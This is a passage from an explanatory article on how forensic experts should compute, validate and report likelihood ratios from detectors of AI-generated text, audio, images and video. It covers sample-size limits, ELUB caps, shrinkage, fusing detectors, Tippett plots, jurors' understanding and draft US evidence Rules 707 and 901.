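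Starting from authentic material can also make synthetic items harder to detect. *DF26* (2026), a test of video detectors, found that both people and software had more difficulty recognising videos generated from a starting image than videos generated from text alone. If someone may have animated a real photograph of the defendant, the expert should estimate the numerator from videos made that way.

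### Recordings with one synthetic sentence

A forger may need to change only a few words of a genuine recording. Malinka and colleagues made four-sentence recordings in which one sentence was synthetic, and one of their examiners compared each with genuine speech by the same person. The software's LR for "same speaker" ranged from 3.1 to 388 for wholly genuine recordings and from 6.6 to 85.7 for the four recordings with one ElevenLabs sentence. The examiner raised the possibility of synthesis for only one of those four.

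Those LRs concern the speaker's identity, so they couldn't have established the recording's origin anyway. But a detector of synthetic speech that averages over the whole recording has a similar problem. In the bell-curve example, one synthetic sentence scoring 4 and three genuine ones scoring −2 average −0.5, which is closer to the typical score of a genuine recording than to that of a synthetic one.

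Testing each sentence separately avoids this dilution, but the expert has to state in the propositions which sentence is in dispute. Suppose a detector flags 95% of synthetic sentences and 1% of genuine ones. If the defendant said from the start that the third sentence was fake, a flag on that sentence has an LR of 95. If the claim is only that one of the recording's four sentences is fake, the expert has to allow for four chances of a false alarm. If errors in different sentences are independent, at least one flag appears in about 95% of recordings with a synthetic sentence and 3.9% of wholly genuine ones, which gives an LR of 24.

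### Genuine speech that a neural network has re-encoded

Some audio software now uses a neural network to compress speech and rebuild it at the other end. Speech generators often use similar networks for their last step. In *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*, Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that most trained detectors respond to traces of this step, which also appear in genuine recordings that have passed through such a network. When they re-encoded the genuine recordings in a standard test, recent detectors did much worse with every compression method except the Descript Audio Codec.

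Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that even the Descript codec mainly harmed the recognition of genuine speech when it compressed heavily, whereas X-Codec mainly harmed the recognition of synthetic speech. The effect on the LR therefore depends on the codec and its settings. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that such codec effects might lead detectors to flag genuine messages from a voice-messaging app.

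If both sides agree that a recording passed through such an app, the comparison recordings have to have passed through it too. Cuccovillo and colleagues point out that anyone could easily re-encode a genuine recording to make a detector flag it. If the other side had a chance to do this, the LR also has to cover the possibility that a person spoke the words and somebody re-encoded the file.

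## How large a likelihood ratio can the data support?

An expert can choose the right authentic and synthetic items and still overstate the evidence if there are too few of them. The scores that most strongly suggest synthetic content lie in a range where the expert has seen few or no authentic items, so the LR there depends mainly on assumptions.

### When no authentic item scores as high

Suppose an expert runs a detector on 300 suitable authentic items, and none scores as high as the questioned item. Dividing by the observed rate of zero would give an infinite LR. But if the true rate is p, the chance that 300 independent items include no such score is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this chance is still about 5%, so the sample can't rule out a rate of 1% at the usual 95% level. For n items, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

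highest plausible rate ≈ 3/n

If 80% of synthetic items score at least as high as the questioned one, these data support an LR of 0.80/0.01 = 80 for such a score. The true LR may be much higher, but 300 items are too few to show that.

| Authentic items, none scoring as high | Highest plausible rate | LR supported if 80% of synthetic items score as high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | about 10% | 8 |
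| 300 | 1% | 80 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 800 |
| 37,500 | 0.008% | 10,000 |

Even if every synthetic item scored that high, an LR of 10,000 would need about 30,000 authentic items.

Conditional calibration makes a large LR harder to support, because each added condition reduces the sample size n. An expert with 3,000 student essays, 30 of them by second-language writers, can support an LR of 800 for students in general but only 8 for second-language writers.

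The number of synthetic items limits the strength of evidence that an item is authentic. If a detector misses none of 100 items from a new generator, its true miss rate could still be 3%, so the lack of a flag supports "authentic" by no more than about 33 to 1.

The items also have to be independent. In *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, Morrison and Poh (2018) get 90 different-speaker comparisons from 10 speakers with two recordings each, but base their allowance for uncertainty on the 10 speakers. By the same reasoning, the frames from 49 real videos in the study of Nicolas Cage deepfakes are closer to 49 independent authentic items than to thousands. If a detector tends to be right or wrong about all the frames in a video together, even a perfect result would support an LR of only about 16.

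Archives from before ChatGPT can supply large authentic samples of human writing, but these help estimate only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* couldn't measure how many AI-written essays its detectors missed, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI.

The image detector in *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) has the same built-in limit as a conformal p-value. Its 5,000 authentic images would allow a false-positive rate as low as 0.02%, but the paper uses 5%, so a flag can't have an LR above 20.

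### Beyond the highest authentic score

Fitted curves give a finite LR even at scores where the sample has no authentic items. In the earlier bell-curve example, a score of 10 has an LR of about 400. Only about one authentic item in 30,000 would score that high, so a sample of 300 almost certainly contains none. The LR of 400 therefore depends on assuming that the bell shape continues beyond the data.

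The assumption would be slightly wrong if one authentic item in 200 belonged to an unnoticed group whose scores were distributed exactly like those of synthetic items. The correct LR at a score of 10 would then be about 134, and no score could have an LR above 200, but the fitted curves give more than 11,000 at a score of 15. A sample of 300 authentic items would include none of these items 22% of the time, and one or two could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

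A simple conversion such as logistic regression is fairly stable where there are plenty of scores, but it extends the same straight line indefinitely, so it can still give likelihood ratios larger than the data support.

Hannig and Iyer (2021), in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*, compare reported LRs with results on items of known origin, one range of LRs at a time. They make no estimates beyond the range of their data. For a system that compared glass from 200 objects, they could not usefully assess LRs above 1,000. They found that a fingerprint system overstated the evidence at LRs up to 10,000, but they had too little data to judge higher LRs.

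### Capping and shrinking the LR

One remedy is to cap the LRs using empirical lower and upper bounds (ELUB), a method Vergeer and colleagues proposed in 2016. It finds the largest LR at which the system would still be useful if it made one more mistake.

Consider someone who thinks the two propositions equally likely beforehand, and for whom a false accusation is θ times as costly as a missed fake. This person should treat an item as synthetic only if its LR is above θ. Ignoring the detector means missing every fake, at an average cost of 1 per synthetic item. Using the detector costs

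θ × share of authentic items with LRs above θ + share of synthetic items with LRs of θ or less

The expert adds one imaginary misleading result to each class, then finds the largest θ for which the total is below 1. That value is the upper cap and replaces any higher LR. The lower cap comes from the same calculation with the classes reversed. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's `lir.algorithms.bayeserror` module calculates both caps from the LRs of items of known origin.

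With 300 authentic items, none above θ, and 80% of synthetic items above it, the total is about θ/301 + 0.20, so the cap is about 240. This is three times the 95% limit of 80, because ELUB allows for one unseen false alarm and the 95% limit allows for three. ELUB prevents absurd values but isn't a 95% guarantee, because if the true false-alarm rate were 1 in 300, a sample of 300 would contain no false alarms 37% of the time.

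A cap also gives every item beyond it the same LR. Shrinkage avoids this by moving all LRs towards 1, and it moves them further when data are scarce. Morrison and Poh tested two versions. The Bayesian version replaces the bell curves with wider, flatter ones that allow for uncertainty about their averages and spread. The other, regularised logistic regression, makes the slope shallower by adding imaginary items at each collected score, half labelled as one class and half as the other. Together, the imaginary items had the weight of five real ones, so they have less influence as the real collection grows.

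They applied these methods to a case about which of two sisters had made a phone call. They had five recordings of each sister.

| Method | Support for the younger sister |
| --- | --- |
| Two bell curves of equal width | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ to 1 |
| Bayesian version | 2,439 to 1 |
| ELUB | 5 to 1 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 4.6 to 1 |

Ten recordings can't justify the first figure, and Morrison and Poh thought the Bayesian results might also be hard to defend. In their simulations with ten scores per class, the Bayesian version still overstated many LRs, while regularised logistic regression almost never did.

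Shrinkage makes LRs worse when they were about right to begin with. Regularising logistic regression raised the Cllr from 0.261 to 0.290 in a voice test and from 0.021 to 0.104 in a glass test. Morrison and Poh point out that Cllr includes no bonus for avoiding overstatement. They prefer the regularised method, but concede that the weight of the imaginary items is essentially arbitrary and that five may have been too many. They didn't rerun the tests with fewer, because they advise experts to fix the weight before seeing any results.

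Wang and Hughes (2021), in *System performance as a function of calibration methods*, compared the same methods on simulated voice scores, repeating each test 100 times. With 20 speakers, ordinary logistic regression had an average Cllr of about 0.38 but varied by 0.27 between repetitions. The regularised version averaged 0.54 and varied by about 0.1. Wang and Hughes recommend ordinary logistic regression when there are more than 40 speakers.

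ELUB did worst in Wang and Hughes's tests, with an average Cllr of about 0.65, but this was probably due more to how the LRs were calculated than to the caps. Wang and Hughes used Morrison and Poh's software, which applies the caps to LRs calculated from bell curves of equal width. Those curves fit the scores poorly, because different-speaker scores varied more than eight times as much as same-speaker scores. In Morrison and Poh's glass test, ELUB had a Cllr of 0.244 with equal-width curves and 0.009 with curves designed for the data.

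### One value or an interval?

The expert with 300 authentic items could tell the court that the LR is "at least 80", or could give a single figure that allows for the uncertainty by averaging over the possible false-alarm rates. If every rate was equally plausible before seeing the data, the probability that the next authentic item scores this high is 1/(n + 2) = 1/302, and the LR is 0.80 × 302, or about 240. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 480.

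Forensic scientists disagree about whether to report the precision of a likelihood ratio (LR). Morrison and Enzinger (2016) argue in *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* that experts should measure and report it, because each LR is an estimate of a true value. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2016) hold in *Reframing the debate* that a probability describes what someone knows at a given time. On this view, the LR already includes all the expert's uncertainty, so an interval around it makes no sense. New data would lead to a new LR without showing that the old one was wrong.

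Martire, Edmond and colleagues (2017), in *On the likelihood of 'encapsulating all uncertainty'*, doubt that a personal LR can include all uncertainty, since it depends on fallible memory, perception and judgement. This objection applies less to the 240 above, which comes from a formula, but the formula doesn't account for doubt about whether the 300 items suit the case.

A court can't multiply its odds by "at least 80" without choosing a value, so it needs a single LR. But the court can't tell from that number alone how much it depends on a few items. The same formula gives an LR of 240 whether none of 300 authentic items or 99 of 30,000 score as high as the questioned one. One more authentic item scoring that high would cut the first LR to about 120 but the second only to 238.

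Morrison's 2017 sequel to *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* proposes a compromise in which the expert reports one LR, from a method that already shrinks it towards 1, and separately reports tests of its precision. The court uses those tests to decide whether the system is good enough, and nobody shrinks the LR again. This seems the most practical answer for detectors too, especially if the expert also gives the counts, such as "none of 300".

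### Adding up evidence within one item

An LR can also become too large because the expert counts the same evidence more than once. Kempton and colleagues assumed that token scores were independent when they added them up, and that assumption is just as doubtful for audio frames and image patches. Neighbouring words share a topic and style, and neighbouring audio frames share a microphone and room.

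The size of the error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose m measurements all follow bell curves of the same width, and every pair has the same correlation r within each class. Then

correct ln LR = sum of the separate ln LRs ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

In the earlier example of 200 tokens with a sum of 10, a correlation of 0.05 makes the divisor 10.95 and cuts the LR from about 22,000 to 2.5. In a longer text, the divisor grows almost as fast as the sum, so extra tokens add little evidence. Real correlations are usually weaker between distant words, so a real text probably falls between this case and full independence.

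Accounting for typicality doesn't prevent this error, as an authorship method called LambdaG shows. LambdaG compares each token's probability under a model of the candidate author's grammar with its probability under models of other writers' grammar. Adding the logarithms of these ratios gives a score in the form of a log-LR that reflects both similarity and typicality. In an earlier evaluation, the raw scores had a Cllr above 1 on all twelve collections. Many scores were between 50 and 100, and a base-10 log-LR of 50 means a likelihood ratio of 10⁵⁰ to 1.

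In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (July 2026) suggest that repetition inflates the scores. After a writer has used a semicolon several times, another one adds little evidence, but LambdaG counts each in full. They cite the case of Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife in writing and used even more semicolons than she did.

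They propose two corrections that need no calibration data:

square-root correction = score ÷ √(number of tokens)

hapax correction = score × (number of tokens that occur only once ÷ number of tokens)

For a 400-token text with a raw score of 40 and 30 hapaxes (words that occur only once in the text), the square-root correction gives a corrected score of 2, which is an LR of 100. The hapax correction gives 3, an LR of 1,000.

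Barlow and colleagues compared both corrections with logistic regression on fifteen English collections. In the tests that varied text length, texts ranged from 100 to 9,500 tokens. The table shows the Cllr for four of the collections.

| Collection | Logistic regression | Square-root correction | Hapax correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat logs | 0.219 | 0.253 | 0.226 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.302 | 0.437 | 0.313 |
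| Enron emails | 0.518 | 0.505 | 0.479 |
| Academic papers | 0.888 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

With each collection weighted equally, the hapax correction did at least as well as logistic regression in 45% of tests, and the square-root correction did so in 25%. The corrections were most useful when calibration data were scarce. On a second email collection with only 40 calibration comparisons, logistic regression sometimes had a Cllr above 1. But with enough text from the known author, its Cllr on that collection fell below 0.005, while the hapax correction's lowest was 0.05. The hapax correction failed on text messages when the known author's sample was only about 100 tokens.

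Barlow and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove mathematically why the corrections work. Their study also concerns identifying a text's author rather than detecting machine writing. Detectors that add up token scores, like the one by Kempton and colleagues, probably show similar inflation, but an expert can't assume that the same corrections would work for them. Machine and human texts may repeat themselves to different degrees, so the hapax correction could change their scores by different amounts.

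Copies of an item cause the same problem. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) adds up a detector's scores for several online versions of one image, giving less weight to scores that image quality makes unreliable. This weighting is sensible for damaged copies, but a plain sum over ten equally good copies would count much the same evidence ten times.

### Combining detectors

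The results of two detectors combine by the rule

LR of both results = LR of A's result × LR of B's result, given A's result

Multiplying the LRs from detectors A and B is correct only if A's result doesn't change B's LR. Suppose each detector flags 95% of synthetic items and 5% of authentic ones, so each flag has an LR of 19 and the product is 361. If the detectors were trained on similar data, B might also flag 80% of the authentic items that A flags. Both would then flag 4% of authentic items and at most 95% of synthetic ones, so the correct LR for two flags would be at most about 24.

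Hannig and Iyer examined a car-paint system that multiplies seven LRs, one for each of seven chemical measurements. It separated same-source from different-source pairs very well, but overstated an LR of 12,000 by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The correct value could therefore be as high as 12 or as low as 0.12, which would favour a different source. Dependence between the measurements is a likely cause, though the individual LRs may also have been wrong.

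Some pairs of detectors make independent errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an open Pangram model and a version of Binoculars on 1.77 million human-written web pages. Both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. At that joint false-positive rate, a flag from both has an LR of at most about 335.

Their misses on AI text were less independent, with a correlation of 0.27 on one collection. If each detector misses 10% of synthetic items, both would miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 3.4% with this correlation. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would then overstate the support for "authentic" more than threefold when neither detector flags an item. Pangram 4, from the same developer as the open model, failed the independence test on AI text, so treating it as a third independent detector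 would count evidence twice.

Fusion avoids double counting by learning how much each score adds to the others. The expert runs the same items of known origin through all the detectors and fits one formula, which *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* gives as

ln LR = α + β₁ × score 1 + β₂ × score 2 + …

*The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a package for speaker recognition, sets all the weights together by minimising a penalty very similar to Cllr. For two equally good detectors whose scores are calibrated log-LRs, the bell-curve formula above gives each a weight of 1/(1 + r). If both give an LR of 14 and r = 0.8, the fused LR is about 19, whereas a plain sum like that of Negroni and colleagues would give 196.

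A second system may therefore add very little. When Morrison and Poh fused two voice-comparison systems that used the same acoustic measurements, the Cllr fell only from 0.261 for the better system to 0.241 for the fused system.

Combining detectors doesn't remove the limit set by the number of authentic items. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of synthetic items and flag 3 of the same 300 authentic ones, but no authentic item is flagged by both. Each detector's flag has an LR of 80% / 1% = 80, and multiplying the two LRs gives 6,400. If the detectors shared a third of their false alarms, both would flag about one authentic item in 300, and the combined LR would be at most 240. A sample of 300 would still show no shared false alarm 37% of the time, so the expert can't tell from this sample which figure is right.

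## How should a system be validated and its result reported in a case?

A court has reason to trust a detector's LR only if someone has tested the whole system, from score to LR, on items like the one in dispute. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) recommends a series of steps for such tests. The steps are meant for systems that compare two recordings and output numerical LRs, so extending them to AI detectors is an argument by analogy, but most need little change.

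### Before scoring the questioned item

The expert first states the propositions, including the relevant population, and describes the conditions of the recording. Suppose a defendant says somebody cloned the voice in a 20-second message sent through a messaging app in January. The propositions might be that the defendant spoke the message into a phone, and that somebody generated it with a cloning program available in January. The expert then needs genuine messages and clones, each about 20 seconds long and sent through the same app.

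The expert fits the conversion on some of these items and tests it on others. Morrison and colleagues recommend using different speakers for the two steps. When speakers are scarce, the expert can use cross-validation, which refits the conversion repeatedly, each time leaving out the speakers in the comparison being tested. For a detector, the expert should keep together items with a common origin, such as a genuine recording and the clone made from it, or several essays by one student. Test items may also overlap with the developer's training data, which a vendor may not disclose, so new or unpublished recordings are the safest to use.

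Someone must judge whether the collected items are close enough to the case, and Morrison and colleagues accept that this judgement is subjective. They recommend saying so in court and giving the reasons for it, along with any measurements of noise, duration or compression that informed it. Making the judgement at the start reduces the risk of bias, because the expert doesn't yet know the result. If the expert can neither find a suitable earlier validation nor collect suitable items, the expert should stop without scoring the questioned item.

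### A validation for a real case

Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022), in *Validations of an alpha version of the E^3^ Forensic Speech Science System*, followed these recommendations for a case about a woman's calls to several call centres. The speakers had Australian accents, and the call centres had saved the questioned calls in three compression formats.

Weber and colleagues ran high-quality recordings of 233 Australian women through software that imitated a mobile network, a landline and each compression format. They trained the later stages of the system on 125 of the women and used the other 108 for calibration and testing, with cross-validation. Each combination of format and duration gave 108 same-speaker LRs and 11,556 different-speaker LRs.

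The researchers ran the same tests on men's voices first. If the system had done badly, they could have changed it without tuning it to the women's recordings, which they were saving for the final test. It did well, so they did not change it. The table shows some of the Cllr values for women.

| Speech in the questioned recording | GSM 06.10 format | G.729a format | G.723.1 format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
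| 5 seconds | 0.374 | 0.451 | 0.456 |
| 10 seconds | 0.251 | 0.349 | 0.238 |
| 30 seconds | 0.150 | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| 90 seconds | 0.095 | 0.081 | 0.088 |

Duration mattered much more than format. An expert who quoted the 90-second figure in a case about a 5-second recording would make the system look four or five times better than it was. For one format, Weber and colleagues judged that the results supported LRs in the hundreds at 5 seconds. At 30 seconds or more, they judged that the results supported LRs in the thousands for "same speaker" and in the tens of thousands for "different speakers". The larger figures deserve some caution because all 11,556 different-speaker comparisons come from the same 108 women.

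They also took precautions against bias. One practitioner marked the relevant speech in the questioned recordings and another marked it in the known ones. A third checked both sets, two months apart, to avoid comparing the voices by ear. Before seeing any score, an expert using a text detector should make similar choices, such as whether to remove quotations from an essay.

### How to read a Tippett plot

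Morrison and colleagues recommend reporting the results as a Cllr and a Tippett plot, which is a graph of every LR in the test on a logarithmic horizontal axis. For a detector, one curve would show the share of synthetic items with an LR at or below each value, and the other would show the share of authentic items with an LR at or above it. For example, the height of the authentic curve at 10 is the share of authentic items that received a misleading LR of 10 or more.

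The curves of a good system are far apart and cross low down, close to an LR of 1. If they cross to the right of 1, the LRs are biased towards "synthetic". In the earlier bell-curve example, where authentic scores averaged −2 and synthetic scores 4, the curves cross at an LR of 2.7 if we read the raw scores as log-LRs, and at 1 after conversion.

LRs can overstate the evidence even when the curves cross at 1, because they may all be too far from 1 in both directions. The heights of the two curves at an LR of 100 provide a test. If LRs of 100 or more are correct, they must occur at least 100 times as often among synthetic items as among authentic ones. In the example, the raw readings reach 100 for 42% of synthetic items and 1.4% of authentic ones, which is only 30 times as often, so they overstate the evidence. After conversion, the shares are 9.6% and 0.05%, a ratio of about 200, so the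 system passes the test.

The test works only where the plot has data. With 300 authentic items, the smallest nonzero share on the authentic curve is one item, or 0.33%, so the curve cannot show a share of 0.05%.

The plot also provides a check on the LR in the case. In an example from Morrison and colleagues, the test LRs range from 1/1,000 to 100, but the LR for the questioned recording is 10,000. They would suspect a mistake, perhaps that the calibration recordings came from the wrong population. An LR just outside the test range would be reasonable.

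### When is a system good enough?

Morrison and colleagues argue that the only logical pass mark for Cllr is 1. A well-calibrated system with a Cllr of 0.9 gives mostly weak LRs, but these still count as evidence, and several weak items supporting the same conclusion can add up to a strong case.

This rule is a sensible test of usefulness, but it offers little protection against overstatement. The raw readings in the bell-curve example passed comfortably, with a Cllr of about 0.6, even though they overstated the strength of a score of 5 by a factor of ten. Morrison and colleagues recognise that a Cllr below 1 does not guarantee good calibration, and say that an expert who sees miscalibration in the Tippett plot should also stop. They set no numerical limit for miscalibration, so two experts could disagree about the same plot.

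Morrison argued in 2021 that casework needs no measure of calibration. His simulations had shown that PAV-based measures penalise well-calibrated systems. He thinks the court should ask whether the expert used an appropriate conversion and fitted it to appropriate data. In one real case he describes, the speakers had West Yorkshire accents and the questioned recordings came from a hidden microphone in a noisy car, but the calibration recordings were high-quality and their speakers had standard southern English accents. If an expert chooses test recordings by the same mistaken criteria, testing on them will not reveal the problem. Similarly, an expert who calibrates and tests a detector only on native speakers' essays would miss any bias against second-language writers.

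An opposing expert may have more options with AI-content detection than with voice comparison. Morrison points out that a critic of a voice comparison rarely has access to the software or the data and can only argue from theory. Anyone can buy access to many AI-content detectors. The opposing expert can collect authentic items that match the case better, run them through the same detector and count how many score at least as high as the questioned one.

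### When several detectors agree

An expert may run several detectors and report that they agree. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) tested three open image detectors on 2,000 images attributed to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 photographs. At least one detector flagged 95.7% of the AI images and 20.7% of the photographs. At least two flagged 69.5% of the AI images and 1.7% of the photographs. Ali reports error rates rather than LRs, but one can calculate an LR for each possible number of flags from the counts.

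| Detectors that flag the image | AI images | Photographs | LR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86 | 1,586 | 1/18 |
| One | 525 | 381 | 1.4 |
| Two | 1,259 | 33 | 38 |
| Three | 130 | 0 | at least 36 |

If only one of the three detectors flags an image, that flag is almost worthless as evidence. But an expert who considered only one detector would give its flag an LR of 5, 14 or about 150, depending on the detector. A side that ran all three and disclosed only the one that flagged the image would therefore mislead the court. The LR in the last row is a lower limit, based on the highest false-positive rate that Ali considers compatible with no false alarms in 2,000 photographs. Multiplying the three separate LRs would give about 11,000, which this test can't confirm.

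None of these LRs would suit a case about a picture from a recent phone, because the photographs were uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014. The AI images came from posts on X, with no verified record of their origin. Counting flags also discards information. One detector flagged only 7.5% of the AI images because its standard threshold was far too high for them, even though its scores separated them from the photographs. An expert who fused the scores could use that separation.

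### Signs of an overstated result

A judge or an opposing expert can look for most of the common faults without knowing how the detector works.

| Sign | What to check |
| --- | --- |
| The report names no relevant population | Which authentic items determined the false-alarm rate, and whether they fit the rival account |
| A vendor's percentage appears as the probability that the item is synthetic | How the vendor defines the percentage, and whether the expert converted it to an LR |
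| The calibration items differ from the questioned item in length, language, genre or compression | How often authentic items that do match receive an LR as high |
| The LR is far higher than any in the test | How many independent authentic items the test included |
| The same people, videos or source recordings appear in the calibration and test sets | A list showing the origin of every item |
| The expert multiplied LRs from several detectors | How often the detectors were wrong together on the same items |
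| The expert chose the comparison items after seeing the score | Dated records of each step |
| The vendor updated the detector after calibration | The version and date of every score |

A vendor can change an online detector without announcing it, which leaves the expert with a conversion from scores to likelihood ratios that was calibrated on an earlier version. The expert can check for this by keeping a few dozen calibration items and scoring them again on the same day as the questioned item. If their scores have changed, the expert has to repeat the calibration.

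Generators can also change without notice. OpenAI said on 19 May 2026 that its images carried SynthID, an invisible watermark. Ali checked 200 AI images posted in late April and found no watermark in the 145 posted before 25 April, but found one in 36 of the 55 posted from that day on. The lack of a watermark therefore supports "authentic" by about 3 to 1 for an image from the later period, but supports neither side for an earlier one. Until Ali's test, an expert relying on OpenAI's announcement would not have known that the change came on 25 April.

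### A model statement

The following statement is for an imaginary case about a student's essay.

> I considered two accounts of this 900-word essay. The first is that one of five named language models wrote it. The second is that a student on the course wrote it, using AI only to correct grammar, as the course allows. Version 4.2 of the detector gave the essay a score of 5.1. I estimate that this score is about 20 times more probable if the first account is true than if the second is. I tested my method on 300 essays by students on similar courses, with their grammar corrected by AI, and on 300 essays generated by the five models, 60 from each. I had used none of these essays to set up the method. It gave a likelihood ratio of 20 or more to 150 of the generated essays and to 2 of the students' essays. The Cllr was 0.37. The probability that AI wrote the essay also depends on the other evidence,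 so my result alone does not establish it. The figure of 20 may be wrong if the writer used a different model or rewrote its output.

Given these counts, the court may ask why the LR isn't 150/2 = 75. That ratio covers all LRs of 20 or more, including much higher ones, whereas the LR of 20 is specific to this essay's score.

European guidance allows experts to describe the strength of the evidence in words as well as report the number. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scale based on the guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes. It describes an LR between 10 and 100 as "moderate support", one between 1,000 and 10,000 as "strong support" and one above a million as "extremely strong support". Experts following the guideline settle on the number first and then look up the words. ISO 21043, an international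 forensic standard whose parts on interpretation and reporting date from 2025, also supports verbal scales. The boundaries between categories are arbitrary and differ from scale to scale.

The European guideline also lets experts assign the two probabilities by judgement when they have no suitable data. This is risky. In one study that the review cites, handwriting examiners' estimates of how often certain features occur were off by 20 percentage points on average. An expert with a detector can usually count how often scores occur instead of estimating it.

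### What lay people make of an LR

Most people do not use LRs as Bayes' rule requires. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on the subject. Many of the experiments asked people for their odds before and after they read the expert's evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the LR that a person effectively applied. When the expert reported an LR of 1 million, the median LR that people applied was often below 10.

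Some of this gap may come from reasonable skepticism. People gave the same LR less weight when it came from a shoeprint than when it came from DNA, perhaps because they didn't believe shoeprints could be so informative. Jurors who have heard that AI detectors are unreliable might discount a detector's LR in the same way. The answer scales also contributed to the gap, since someone who can only choose whole percentages from 1 to 99 can't express an LR above 9,801.

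The review suggests that people may sort LRs into two groups, weak and strong, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. In one experiment, participants responded similarly to LRs of 5 and 55, and similarly to LRs of 550, 5,500 and 550,000. If this is right, inflating an LR from 80 to 800 could influence a jury more than inflating it from 8,000 to 8 million. The idea still needs a direct test, because most of the experiments compared only two values.

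People sometimes take "weak support" for one side as support for the other. In a 2014 experiment by Martire and colleagues, 64% of participants made this mistake when they read only the words, 32% when they also saw the whole verbal scale, and 13% when they read a number. Detector scores often give weak LRs, so this is a good reason to report the number.

Explaining what an LR means seems to help only a little. Thompson and colleagues (2025) showed participants a video of an expert's testimony, with or without an explanation. Of those who heard the explanation, 13% committed the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 17% of the others. These figures leave out people who started at even odds, because for them the fallacy and the correct answer look identical. Only 3% of those who heard the explanation and 0.7% of the others updated their odds correctly. The review concludes that existing research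 doesn't show which way of presenting an LR is best.

### Where US law stands

In the US federal courts, an expert who relies on a detector already has to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side calling the expert must show that the testimony will help the court, is based on enough data, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the facts of the case. Validation under case conditions bears most directly on the last requirement, and a detector's accuracy on its vendor's own benchmark is weak evidence that it has been met.

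Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert, for instance when a witness prints out a detector's result. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal judiciary, proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standards. It published the proposal in August 2025, and the comments were mixed. Some critics saw no problem to solve yet, and most found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

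In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being. It prepared a new draft that covers only "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice. An expert would have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and other proof would be enough only in exceptional circumstances. Commercial detectors could have difficulty meeting this standard, because an outside expert may be able to show that a detector works but not explain how. Some commentators had argued that unbiased validation tests should be enough.

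In June the Standing Committee, which reviews such proposals, sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The drafters scheduled an October symposium on whether any new rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

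Alleged deepfakes raise a separate issue because the side offering the item says it is real. Under the existing Rule 901, that side needs only enough evidence that a jury could find the item authentic. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft rule that would raise this standard if the opponent first made a threshold showing that AI fabricated the item. The side offering it would then have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee has not adopted this draft either.

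*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication, and nobody has established that AI produced the material.

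Under the draft deepfake rule, whether a jury sees a recording could depend on whether the detector's result is reported as an LR or a percentage. Suppose the opponent's detector gives an LR of 20 in favour of "synthetic", and the judge's prior probability of a fake, based on the other evidence, is 1 in 100. The probability of a fake rises to about 17%, so the recording is still more likely than not to be authentic and the judge should admit it. If the detector instead displayed "97% AI" and the judge took that as the probability of a fake, the judge would exclude the recording.
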